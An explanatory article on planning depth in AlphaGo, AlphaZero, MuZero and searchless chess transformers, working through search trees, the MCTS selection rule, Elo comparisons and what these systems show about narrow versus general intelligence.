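# Does the planning depth of AlphaGo and similar systems carry over to tasks that need little lookahead, and what does that show about narrow and general intelligence?

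## What do planning depth and general intelligence mean?

AlphaGo is a computer program that Google's DeepMind built to play the board game Go. In October 2015 it became the first program to beat a professional player on a full-sized board without a handicap, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one. AlphaGo chooses its moves by searching through possible continuations and judging positions with neural networks trained on a very large number of games. DeepMind followed it with AlphaZero, which plays chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go, and with MuZero, which learns to predict the consequences of its moves, so its search does not need the rules.

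People disagree about what these victories show. In *Alphago Is Not the Solution to AI*, Langford objected to press reports that treated the Go result as a sign that true AI needed no further big breakthroughs. A common form of the objection is that Go is a specialised domain and most everyday physical tasks need little lookahead, so mastery of Go is poor evidence about intelligence in general. But "planning", "depth" and "general" each have several senses, and people who use them differently can easily argue past each other.

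### A choice between three moves

Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is small enough to show most of the basic concepts at once. Suppose it is X's turn on this board, where the letters mark the empty squares:

```
 a | X | b
---+---+---
 X | O | O
---+---+---
 c | O | X
```

The **state** is the marks on the board and whose turn it is. X has three possible **actions**: take a, b or c. A **model** is anything that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Here the rules of the game predict it perfectly, but they don't determine which reply O will choose.

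None of the three moves wins at once, so X has a reason to look further. **Lookahead** means working out what would follow from possible actions before choosing one. If X writes the possibilities down as branches, starting from the current state, the result is a **search tree**. This one contains six complete games:

| X plays | O replies | X finishes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | c | X wins |
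| a | c | b | X wins |
| b | a | c | draw |
| b | c | a | X wins |
| c | a | b | draw |
| c | b | a | X wins |

O will presumably pick the reply that is best for O, so X should judge each move by its worst outcome. Move a guarantees a win because it makes two threats at once and O can block only one. The worst outcome of b or c is a draw.

X could also find the right move without drawing the tree. A **value function** estimates how well things will turn out from a given state. A crude one for this game counts the lines that hold two Xs and an empty square. Taking square a leaves two such lines and taking b or c leaves one, so X only needs to look one move ahead. A **policy** gives each possible action a probability in the current state. A policy that puts 90 percent on square a and 5 percent on each of the others will usually play the winning move with no lookahead. Searchless play means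 picking a move directly from a network's output, without building a tree of future moves.

How much lookahead a position needs therefore depends partly on the player. A player who can only recognise a finished game has to look three moves ahead here. A player with the counting rule has to look only one move ahead, and a player with a good policy doesn't have to look ahead at all. Anyone who says that a task "needs" deep planning is implicitly assuming something about how good the player's judgement already is.

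### Depth, length and computation

**Planning depth** is the number of future steps an agent considers before it acts. It differs from **task length**, which is the number of steps needed to complete the task. A two-kilometre walk to a shop takes about 2,500 footsteps, but the walker can choose nearly every one based on what is underfoot. A Go player placing a single stone may have to think through a forced sequence of dozens of moves to see whether a group of stones survives.

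Planning depth depends on what counts as a step. *DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World* (2018) gives the example of a fire alarm in an apartment building. A person heads for the door, the hall and the stairs, whereas a robot that planned one footstep at a time might spend enormous effort on which foot to start with. The person's plan covers the whole task in three steps if each step is a part of the route, but the person looks almost no distance ahead if each step is a footstep. The psychology paper *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) lists navigation and preparing a meal alongside strategy games as activities that involve planning.

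Their own experiments offer one of the few careful measurements of planning depth in people. Participants played a larger relative of noughts and crosses, trying to get four in a row on a 4-by-9 board. For each participant, the researchers fitted a computer model that scores positions by simple features, grows a tree of continuations from the best-looking moves, drops weak branches and sometimes overlooks a feature. They defined planning depth as the length of the principal variation, the sequence of best moves for both sides in the model's tree. The fitted depth was 4 to 6 moves, higher than earlier studies found or players' own accounts suggest. This figure calls for some caution, because the later moves in the sequence are looser than the early ones and the model often keeps searching after its choice has settled, which may inflate the figure.

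Skill also depends on more than planning depth. Over five sessions, 30 participants gained about 90 points of Elo, a rating scale on which a player rated 400 points higher has an expected score of about 91 percent. Van Opheusden and colleagues attributed about 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention.

The amount of computation used for each decision is another separate quantity. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) varied it independently of search depth in MuZero. They set one limit on how deep the search tree could go and another on the search budget, which is the number of imagined states the program adds to the tree before it moves. For Go on a 9-by-9 board, their standard budget was 150 states. An empty board has 81 points, so with the same amount of computation a program could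 try every first move and have 69 states left for replies, or ignore most first moves and follow a few lines much deeper.

More thinking time does not always lead to better decisions. When van Opheusden and colleagues limited players to 5, 10 or 20 seconds a move, planning depth rose with the time allowed but playing strength did not. According to their model, players with the most time also overlooked more features of the board, which may explain why they did not play better.

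### Lookahead without a visible tree

So far lookahead has meant **explicit search**, a step in the program that builds and compares possible futures one by one, outside the network's single pass from input to output. AlphaGo uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which spends most of its effort on the moves that look best so far. But a network can also learn to look ahead internally, which makes it harder to tell from a system's design whether it plans.

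The clearest demonstration comes from Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. Its designers gave the network no model of the game and no search procedure, only three rounds of internal computation before each move. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it meets three conditions:

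- it forms plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions;
- it evaluates them by predicting their consequences;
- the plans influence what it does.

To test for this, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict, from the network's internal activity at each square, whether the agent would later push a box off that square and in which direction. The predicted directions formed routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, the network began with a shorter route that could not work and replaced it with a longer one that could. The researchers could also steer the agent's behaviour by altering these internal representations, which is the best reason to regard the routes as plans rather than a by-product. Playing without a search tree outside the network therefore does not show how much the network looks ahead internally.

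### Planning before the game and during it

A program can plan when it has to act, or it can plan beforehand to improve a policy that then acts quickly. A University of Edinburgh lecture illustrates the difference with chess. Before the game, a player can take as long as necessary and aim for a policy that covers every possible state. During the game, the player has seconds or minutes and needs a move only for the current position. Researchers call planning at the moment of acting decision-time planning. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts it with background planning, in which an agent uses a model to improve itself while it is not interacting with the real environment.

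A noughts and crosses player could work through the table above at home, memorise "take a", and play that move the next day without thinking. An observer would see no lookahead, although the skill came entirely from lookahead.

MuZero uses search both to pick moves during training games and to produce targets from which its network learns. Hamrick and colleagues switched three uses of search on and off separately: producing learning targets, choosing moves in training, and choosing moves in the final test. They found that planning helped most in the learning process. A system that acts with a planning depth of zero may still get much of its ability from planning during training.

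### What "general" can mean

In the most familiar sense, a general system is **good at many tasks**. In AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), a podcast interview, the former DeepMind engineer Ngo described artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that performs comparably to humans on a wide range of tasks, and conceded that this was not very precise. Ngo added that the system performs this well because it has the same general intelligence that humans have. Being good at many tasks is a weaker condition on its own, because a large collection of separately built skills could meet it.

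General intelligence can also mean the ability to **learn new tasks quickly**. In *The limits of machine intelligence*, Shevlin, Vold and colleagues (2019) treat learning and flexibility as central to intelligence. For them, a person is more intelligent than AlphaGo, even without faster processing or better arithmetic, because the person can apply the same mental resources to a vastly broader set of tasks. They also describe a competition that tests for this directly. Artificial agents explore a simulated playground and then face problems from animal research, such as getting around obstacles to reach a reward, without having practised those problems.

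People also call a system general when its developers built it by **a method that works on many tasks**. Hamrick and colleagues ran MuZero on eight tasks in five domains, including two Atari video games, Sokoban, 9-by-9 Go and the control of simulated bodies. They used the same method throughout, but tuned it for each domain and trained it on each task. A method can be general in this sense even if every system it produces is narrow. The system trained to play Go, for example, cannot make a simulated humanoid stand up.

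These senses are relevant to what could carry over from AlphaGo to other work. Researchers use **transfer** to mean applying something learned or designed for one task to another, and three things could transfer from AlphaGo.

One thing that could carry over is the trained program, including what its networks have learned about Go. If it did, AlphaGo would be good at more than one task. Another is the method, which developers could apply from scratch to a new problem. Success there would be evidence that the method is general.

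The last candidate is the general ability to look ahead, using a model to work through consequences in any subject. This ability bears most closely on quick learning. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* describes quick adaptation of behaviour, given an accurate model, as a key advantage of decision-time planning. If the rules of noughts and crosses change so that three in a row loses, a memorised policy becomes useless, while a player who searches the tree needs only the new rule. However, a player in an unfamiliar setting may not have an accurate model.

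### The argument in numbered form

With these terms in place, the common argument about AlphaGo looks like this:

1. AlphaGo's strength comes from learned evaluation of positions combined with deep search, in a specialised domain.
2. Everyday physical tasks need little lookahead.
3. Therefore, skill at deep planning is weak evidence about general intelligence.

The conclusion relies on everyday physical tasks being a fair sample of what general intelligence is for, an assumption that people who make the argument tend to leave unstated. Someone who thinks first of science, engineering or running a company would choose a different sample, which premise 2 would not cover.

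The conclusion also depends on what is supposed to carry over. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, a written exchange with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, Ngo is discussing trained programs when he observes that policies which beat humans at Go are "still nowhere near generalising to anything else". The computer scientist Pedro Domingos expressed doubt about the method, telling Quanta Magazine (2018) that he was unsure whether the ideas in AlphaZero generalise readily, because games are so unusual. Shevlin and colleagues draw a lesson about the games themselves, that playing chess or Go does not require general intelligence. A person could consistently accept Ngo's observation, reject Domingos's doubt, and still hold that the ability to look ahead is part of what makes human intelligence general.

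## How does AlphaGo choose a move?

People commonly attribute AlphaGo's strength to learned evaluation combined with deep search. Before any match, DeepMind trained neural networks to suggest promising moves and estimate who is winning. During a game, the program uses those networks to explore continuations of the current position, then plays the move that the search examined most.

### Why Go is too large to search completely

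A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, according to Plaat's textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) puts the average length of a Go game at about 200 moves. With 250 choices per move, there are roughly 10⁴⁸⁰ possible games of that length, and about 10³⁶⁰ even for a short game of 150 moves. Different move orders often lead to the same position, so the number of legal positions is smaller, but still about 10¹⁷⁰ according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

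A program can stop searching before the end of the game. Chess programs traditionally look a limited number of moves ahead and then apply a value function to the positions they reach. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, evaluated 200 million positions per second. At that speed, a program could check every sequence of six chess moves in about nine seconds. In Go, checking every sequence of four moves would take 20 seconds, five moves would take 80 minutes and six would take two weeks.

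Chess programs avoid much of this work with alpha-beta search, which abandons a move as soon as it finds a reply that makes the move worse than an alternative already examined. Plaat shows that in the best case this doubles the depth a program can reach with the same effort. But even in that case, a machine as fast as Deep Blue would need nearly three hours to look ten moves ahead in Go.

Judging the positions where the search stops was the more serious obstacle. In chess, counting the pieces gives a rough idea of who is ahead. In Go, stones don't move and can influence the board for the rest of the game, and nobody had found a quick rule that estimated territory well enough. Go programs modeled on chess programs therefore stayed at amateur level.

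Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, offered a way round this problem. In its original form, it judges a position by playing random moves to the end of the game many times and counting the wins. This took Go programs to a strong amateur level, but random moves are a poor guide to what good players would do. In the blog post that announced AlphaGo, Silver and Hassabis (2016) described two networks that make the search manageable. A policy network narrows the search to the most likely moves, and a value network shortens it by estimating the winner without playing the game out.

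### How DeepMind trained the networks

DeepMind first trained a policy network to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 30 million positions from their games. The network received each board as a stack of 48 grids, some of which encoded Go concepts, such as how many empty points adjoin a group of stones. It predicted the human move 57 percent of the time, up from the previous record of 44 percent.

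The researchers also used human games to train a much cruder policy that uses only small patterns of stones. Plaat reports that it matched the human move 24 percent of the time. But it chose a move in 2 microseconds, which made it 1,500 times faster than the main network and fast enough to play out whole games during a search.

The next stage was self-play, in which a copy of the imitation network played against earlier versions of itself. After each game, the training procedure made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's moves less likely. This changed the goal from imitating experts to winning. The training lasted one day and covered about 1.3 million games.

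Plaat reports how both networks did against Pachi, an open-source Go program that uses Monte Carlo tree search. Without any search, the imitation network won 11 percent of its games and the self-play network won 85 percent. The self-play games at this stage did not use tree search either, so AlphaGo's improvement did not come from search. But Pachi was far below professional strength, so the 85 percent win rate is weak evidence of how the network would have done against a champion.

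Finally, the researchers trained the value network on 30 million positions, each taken from a separate game played by the self-play policy and paired with that game's result. They used only one position per game because consecutive positions differ by a single stone and share the same outcome, so a network trained on whole games could memorise results instead of learning to judge positions. The value network estimates who would win from any position if both sides continued to play like the self-play policy. It does this in a single pass, without playing out the rest of the game.

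DeepMind used the imitation network to guide the search, although the self-play network played much better. The team suggested that the imitation network spreads its probability over several good moves, while the self-play network concentrates on one. A search needs several promising moves to compare, and a network that nearly always puts most of its probability on one move provides few alternatives. Plaat still finds the choice surprising and thinks the reasons need more study.

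### One search, step by step

During a game, AlphaGo keeps a tree of positions, with the current position at its root. For every move in the tree it stores three numbers: the probability the policy network assigned to it, the number of times the search has tried it, and the average result of those tries. The program then repeats the following cycle, called a simulation, until it has to move.

1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, the program follows the move with the highest score, then the highest-scoring reply, and so on until it reaches the edge of the tree. The score combines the three stored numbers.
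2. **Expansion.** The program adds new positions at the edge, and the policy network gives a probability to each legal move there. AlphaGo expands a position only after the search has reached it a certain number of times.
3. **Evaluation.** The value network estimates the winner from the position at the edge. AlphaGo also plays one quick game from there to the end with the crude fast policy.
4. **Backup.** The program carries the result back along the path to the root. Every move on the path gains one visit, and its average changes to include the new result. A good result for one player counts as a bad one for the other.

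*Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021), a review of the method, describes the general form of the evaluation as a weighted average of the value network's estimate and the result of the quick game. The 2016 program weighted the two equally. If the value network estimated a 60 percent chance of winning and the quick game ended in a win, the combined result was 0.8, the average of 0.6 and 1.

When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move its search has tried most often from the current position, even if another move has a better average result. A move tried only once may have a high average by luck. The search tries a move hundreds of times only if its results stay good as the opponent's replies are explored.

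Averaging can also overrate a move early in the search, because it includes replies that a good opponent would avoid. In the noughts and crosses position from the previous section, X can play b, after which one reply leads to a draw and the other lets X win. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5, the two replies average 0.75, although a sensible opponent would choose the draw. The error shrinks as the search continues, because the search chooses O's replies by how well they work for O. More and more visits go to the drawing reply, and the average falls towards 0.5.

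Averaging also suits neural networks, because their estimates contain errors. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) point out in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that alpha-beta search passes the largest errors up to the root. If a program takes the best of a hundred slightly wrong estimates, it will tend to pick one that is too high. Averaging over a large part of the tree tends to cancel out such errors.

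### The selection rule

In the selection step, the program picks the move with the largest value of

**Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)**

The symbols have these meanings:

- Q is the average result of the simulations that went through this move, here from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win.
- P is the move's prior, the probability that the policy network gave it before any search.
- N is the number of visits to this move so far.
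- The total visits are the visits to all the moves available in this position, added together.
- c is a constant that sets how much weight the second part of the formula gets.

Q is higher for moves that have done well so far. The rest of the formula is a bonus for moves that the policy network rates highly but the search has not yet tried much. The bonus shrinks each time the search tries the move, so the search keeps choosing a highly rated move only if it leads to good results.

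Suppose there are three possible moves, c is 1, and the search has made 15 visits in total. The square root of 15 is about 3.873.

| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.211 | 0.711 |
| Second | 0.3 | 4 | 0.55 | 0.232 | 0.782 |
| Third | 0.1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.194 | 0.594 |

The program tries the second move, even though the policy network gave the first twice the probability. Suppose this visit returns 0.30. The second move then has five visits, and its average drops from 0.55 to 0.50. The total is 16 visits, whose square root is 4, and the three scores become 0.718, 0.700 and 0.600. The next simulation therefore goes to the first move. If the visit had returned anything above about 0.39, the search would have tried the second move again.

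The constant c determines how readily the search tries moves other than those doing best. Plaat gives a value of 5 for AlphaGo, while many earlier Go programs used less than 0.75. A very low prior can still keep a good move out of the search for a long time. For example, with c at 1, an untried move might have a prior of 1 percent and a Q counted as 0. If the leading move's score stays at 0.6, the search will not try the untried move until the total passes 3,600 visits.

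AlphaGo's search overcame a poor recommendation at a famous moment in its match against Lee Sedol. The two played five games in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016. At move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone so far from where a professional would play that many spectators assumed someone had misplaced it. Lee took nearly fifteen minutes to reply and later lost the game.

Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten 5–0 the previous October, later looked at the program's records at DeepMind, which indicated that a human player would hardly consider the move. A few turns earlier, AlphaGo's planned move had been different, and it changed only after Lee played move 36. Fan Hui's account, which Plaat quotes, fits the selection rule well, because a policy trained on human games gave the move little support, but its search results were good enough to make up for that. Lee won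 only the fourth game, helped by a move of his own that commentators regard as brilliant.

### How far ahead did AlphaGo look?

According to Silver and Hassabis, AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue, which would mean tens of thousands per second if the two programs had similar amounts of time. AlphaZero allows a closer comparison because it played chess against Stockfish, a leading conventional program. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions per second and Stockfish 70 million. Google DeepMind (2018) later gave 60,000 and about 60 million. The ratio is around a thousand to one in both cases.

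Depth is harder to compare. Plaat says that Deep Blue typically searched 6 to 8 moves ahead, and more than 20 in some lines. He counts each player's turn as one move, but chess players usually count a turn by each side as one move. If the figure originally followed chess usage, it would be twice as large by Plaat's count. Silver and Hassabis give no depth for AlphaGo. A single number would describe its search tree poorly, because the search follows a few lines far ahead and drops most others almost immediately.

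The policy network lets AlphaGo search deeper by narrowing the moves it considers. Suppose a program can run 1,600 simulations and each adds one position to the tree. If it treats all 250 moves equally, it can try every first move and about 2 percent of the replies. If the policy network narrows the choice to three moves in each position, 1,600 simulations cover every remaining sequence of six moves and part of the seventh level. The extra depth is useful only if the network suggests good moves, since the program ignores all the others.

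The 2016 program also looked ahead to the end of the game, but only by playing quick games with the fast policy, which could run for perhaps more than a hundred moves. Each quick game follows a single line of weak moves and compares no alternatives, so it gives a rough estimate of who is winning rather than a plan. Plaat observes that the strategic effects of a Go move usually lie beyond the reach of any search, and that the evaluation has to account for them. AlphaGo's "deep search" therefore compares moves carefully over the next stretch of the game and relies on learned judgement for most of the rest.

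### How search became the network's teacher

In October 2017, DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and learned without human games. Google DeepMind (2017) reported that it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. AlphaZero followed in December and applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi and Go. Across these versions, DeepMind removed several parts of AlphaGo's original design.

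| | AlphaGo (2016) | AlphaGo Zero (2017) | AlphaZero (2017–18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | about 30 million positions | none | none |
| Board input | stones plus Go concepts | stones, recent moves, whose turn | pieces, recent moves, whose turn, special rules |
| Networks | separate policy, value and fast policy | one, with two outputs | one, with two outputs |
| Judging new positions | value network and quick games | value output only | value output only |
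| Use of the Go board's symmetry | yes | yes | no |

The most important change in AlphaGo Zero was that its network learned from the results of tree search, which the program ran before every move of its training games. In 2016, DeepMind had trained AlphaGo's networks before adding tree search.

For each position in a training game, the program runs 1,600 simulations and records what share of the visits each move received. It then picks a move according to those shares and continues until the game ends. Every position yields one training example with three parts: the board, the visit shares and the final result. The training procedure adjusts the network so that its policy output moves closer to the visit shares and its value output moves closer to the result. Silver and colleagues write the quantity to be minimised as

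**(z − v)² − Σ π log p**

plus a small penalty that discourages extreme settings in the network. Here z is the game's result (1 for a win, −1 for a loss), v is the network's prediction of it, π is a move's share of the visits, and p is the probability that the network gave that move. The symbol Σ means adding up over all the moves.

Suppose that in the earlier example, where three moves had priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the second move turns out best after 100 visits, and the counts are 30, 65 and 5. The targets for the network are then 0.30, 0.65 and 0.05. The policy part of the formula is 1.05 with the old priors, and it falls to 0.79 if the network matches the targets exactly. The next time a similar position comes up, the network will give the second move the highest prior from the start, and the search can use its visits to look for a better move.

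This is like the noughts and crosses player working through the tree at home and memorising the answer, but on a much larger scale. Search finds better moves than the network does alone. The network then learns to produce those moves in a single pass, and the next search starts from the improved network. At first, both outputs are random and only the scores of finished games are reliable. Because the opponent is always equally strong, the difficulty rises gradually. Plaat compares this to a school curriculum and credits it with much of the training speed. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days and had overtaken the Lee Sedol version after 36 hours.

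A system that learns from its own games could easily get stuck repeating its own habits. DeepMind therefore added random noise to the priors at the root, so that the search might visit even moves with low priors. For the first 30 moves of each game, the program also chose moves at random, in proportion to how often the search had visited them, to vary the openings. It trained on examples from the latest 500,000 games. The loop works, but Plaat notes that groups trying to reproduce the results spent a great deal of time adjusting settings.

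AlphaZero simplified the procedure further by continually updating a single network, whereas AlphaGo Zero had adopted a new network only after it won 55 percent of its games against the old one. AlphaZero also uses almost identical settings for chess, shogi and Go, though DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. In 100-game matches, it lost no games to the chess program Stockfish and eight to Elmo, a champion shogi program, and it beat a version of AlphaGo Zero 60–40 at Go.

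These changes make it harder to separate how much of AlphaGo's strength comes from learned evaluation and how much from search. In the 2016 program the two are fairly easy to tell apart, because the networks learned from human moves and from self-play without search. AlphaGo Zero's network learned largely from search, so switching off search during a match would show how well the network plays alone but would not remove what it had learned from earlier searches.

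### What stayed specific to board games

Silver and colleagues describe AlphaZero as starting with no knowledge of the games except their rules. The program uses the rules to determine the position after each imagined move, to recognise when a game is over and to score it. Because the rules are exact, a position twenty moves into the tree is the one those moves would produce in a real game, although the network may misjudge it. A program that had to predict the results of its actions could make an error at every step and base further predictions on it. MuZero later faced this problem because it learns its own model.

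In chess, shogi and Go, the players can also see the whole position. AlphaZero can therefore start its search from the actual position and work out every legal reply. In poker, a player can't see the other hands, so there is no single known position from which to start the search.

Each game also ends with an indisputable result, which is the z in the training formula. Everything the value output learns ultimately comes from that result. The designers did not have to decide what counts as doing well or how to weigh one goal against another. They declared a draw in chess and shogi games that ran too long.

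Finally, the program can play as many games as the available computers allow. AlphaZero used 5,000 specialised processors to generate 21 million training games for Go, 24 million for shogi and 44 million for chess. AlphaGo Zero trained on fewer games, 4.9 million, but two people playing one-hour games without a break would need about 560 years to play that many.

The designers also built in a few smaller pieces of knowledge about the games. They matched the network's inputs to the board's grid, wrote a separate encoding of the pieces and moves for each game, and scaled the random noise to the usual number of legal moves. Adapting the program to another board game would mean redoing these parts, but the search and the training procedure could stay the same. A task without exact rules or a clear final score would require changing the method itself.

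## How much of a game program's strength comes from looking ahead?

One way to measure what search adds during a game is to switch it off and see how many rating points the program loses, although the network keeps what it learned from earlier searches.

### Go with the search switched off

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind ran this test in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). They entered AlphaGo Zero's bare network in a tournament against full Go programs, with five seconds per move.

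| Player | Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |

Elo predicts results from the difference between two ratings. If one player is D points ahead, that player's expected score per game is

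**1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))**

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Search is worth 2,130 points to AlphaGo Zero, so the formula gives the bare network about one win in 210,000 games against the full program. Nobody could play enough games to check such a figure, but the full program would clearly win almost every time.

The network alone is still a strong player. Its expected score is about 37 percent against AlphaGo Fan, which ran its search on 176 graphics processors, and about 2 percent against AlphaGo Lee. A single pass through a better network therefore came close to matching AlphaGo Fan's older network and large search, but it was far weaker than the version that beat Lee Sedol.

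The zero point of an Elo scale is arbitrary, so the ratio of 3,055 to 5,185 does not show that the network supplies 59 percent of the strength. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would raise that figure to 66 percent without changing any of the predictions.

AlphaGo Zero was slow to learn ladders, which hints at what is hard for a network to learn. In a ladder, one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, and the result may depend on a single stone at the far end. Human beginners learn ladders early, but AlphaGo Zero learned them much later in training than many subtler ideas, which surprised Silver and colleagues. A plausible explanation is that a ladder is easy to follow one move at a time but hard to judge at a glance.

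### Chess without a search tree

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test of this kind in chess, in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They used the chess engine Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position from 10 million games on the website Lichess. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict these 15.3 billion estimates. The network has 270 million parameters, or adjustable numbers. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

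Such a player could not do well just by memorising answers, because almost every game soon reaches a position that is not in the training data. Ruoss and colleagues also tested it on 10,000 chess puzzles, and only 1.3 percent of those positions were in the training data.

They compared the network with AlphaZero and with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. They tested each program's policy alone, its value function alone, and the full program with 400 simulations per move.

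| Player | Engine tournament | Online, against bots | Online, against people | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270-million-parameter transformer | 2299 | 2299 | 2895 | 95.4% |
| Leela, policy only | 2292 | 2224 | – | 88.6% |
| Leela, value only | 2418 | 2318 | – | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | 2858 | 2620 | – | 99.6% |
| AlphaZero, policy only | 1777 | – | – | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value only | 1992 | – | – | 82.0% |
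| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2470 | – | – | 95.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 | 2713 | – | 99.8% |

In the tournament, search raises Leela's rating from 2292 to 2858. With this 566-point advantage, Leela with search would score about 96 percent against its own policy without search. For AlphaZero, the gap is 693 points, or a score of about 98 percent.

The smaller part of this gain requires only one step of lookahead. A value-only player tries each legal move, evaluates the resulting position, and plays the move with the best evaluation. This player is 126 points stronger than the policy alone for Leela and 215 points stronger for AlphaZero. The comparison is imperfect because the policy and the value function are different outputs, and one may be better than the other. The remaining 440 points for Leela and 478 for AlphaZero come from searching further.

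The transformer uses no search tree when it plays, but its skill comes from planning that Stockfish did beforehand. Stockfish searched for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in the training data, a total of 8,864 days of computing, or about 24 years. The transformer is still weaker than the version of Stockfish that supplied this data, with an expected score of about 9 percent against it.

Ruoss and colleagues had to correct a weakness that lookahead would normally prevent. When several moves were all winning, the network rated them about equally, so the program could switch between winning plans without finishing the game. In one position, a smaller version chose a checkmate in five moves over one in three. The researchers therefore added a rule for positions in which the five best moves all scored above 99 percent. The program checked those scores with Stockfish and, if they were confirmed,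 played whichever of the five Stockfish rated highest. So the program used some search, but only when it had practically won already.

### Why ratings from different pools can't be compared

In the tournament where both played, Leela with search finished 559 points ahead of the transformer, with a rating of 2858. The transformer's rating of 2895 comes from games against people, so comparing it directly with Leela's tournament rating would wrongly suggest that the transformer is slightly stronger.

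Elo ratings describe differences within a group of players who play each other. If two groups rarely meet, their ratings may not be comparable. The tournament's scale also had no natural starting point, so Ruoss and colleagues set it by giving their largest network the rating it had earned against online bots, which is why 2299 appears twice in that network's row.

"Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" offers three possible reasons why the same network rates 596 points higher against people than against bots. People tend to resign lost games, so the network seldom has to finish them. Most people on Lichess rarely play bots, so ratings in the two pools may not be comparable. And bots may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

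The choice of opponents also affects the estimated value of search. Running 400 simulations raises Leela's rating by 566 points in the tournament but by 396 against online bots. These gains correspond to expected scores of 96 and 91 percent against Leela without search.

Ruoss and colleagues describe their network's play against humans as grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, think this goes beyond the evidence and prefer "master". Online ratings are well above face-to-face ratings for players of equal strength, and nobody has tested these networks in slow games.

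### How far searchless chess had come by 2026

Later networks got better results from much less computation. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a transformer that treats each square of the board as a separate input and can learn which squares matter to each other, such as the two ends of a diagonal. Its policy alone used about a thirtieth of the computation of Ruoss's network and reached a rating of 2347, on a scale that fixes Ruoss's network at 2299.

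*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents an improved version. Its policy is rated 2374 and its value-only player 2466, on a scale fixed in the same way. The value-only rating is almost the same as AlphaZero's 2470 with 400 simulations, although the two ratings come from separate tournaments and have margins of error of up to 36 points. A better network without search can therefore roughly match an older one that searches a good deal. But the better network also learned from search, because its training games came from a version of Leela that examined 600 positions before each move.

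Better networks have not made search redundant at the top level. When Monroe and colleagues replaced an older network in the full Leela engine with the new one, which was of similar size, Leela gained over 100 points. Still using search, it went on to beat Stockfish in the final of a major computer chess cup. Without search, the new network's policy was 278 points stronger than the old one's. The gain may have been smaller with search because search was making up for some of the older network's weaknesses, but strong engines also draw more games, which shrinks the differences in their ratings.

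Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve the Chessformer network further without any search. A network trained to copy a search learns from positions that a searching player reaches, which differ from those it reaches on its own. They therefore had Chessformer play against itself and reinforced moves that improved its chances of winning. They also penalised it for abandoning moves that the original network rated highly. After about 2,000 training steps, its accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9 to 94.9 percent. Its playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly, by at most 17 points across the variants they tried.

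For comparison, Miłosz and colleagues trained the same network only on puzzle solutions. Its puzzle accuracy rose to 96.8 percent, but its rating fell by 258 points and it scored about 22 percent against the original. They attribute the fall to training on a fixed set of positions that differ from those in the network's own games. Puzzle scores are therefore a poor measure of playing strength. The transformer from 2024 solved almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero with search, 95.4 percent compared with 95.6, but was rated 171 points lower.

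Puzzles are more useful for measuring how accuracy changes with the distance to the goal. Miłosz and colleagues tested the original network on forced checkmates of different lengths. A solution counted only if every move kept the mate within reach, so longer puzzles offer more chances for error. Dividing each success rate by the rate for mates one move shorter separates this effect from the difficulty of the first move, if a position reached during a solution is as hard as a fresh puzzle of the same length.

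| Checkmate in | Puzzles solved | Rough accuracy on the first move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| 4 | 77.2% | 83% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 75% |

A mate in five takes nine turns, counting both players. The network still picks the right first move about three times in four, but its accuracy falls steadily as the mate gets further away. An exhaustive search would find all of these mates if it had enough time.

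### Trading search for training

If better networks can replace some search, it should be possible to measure how much search a given improvement in the network replaces. Jones (2021) measured this for Hex in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and each tries to connect their own two sides. The game suits this purpose because its rules are simple and its board can be any size.

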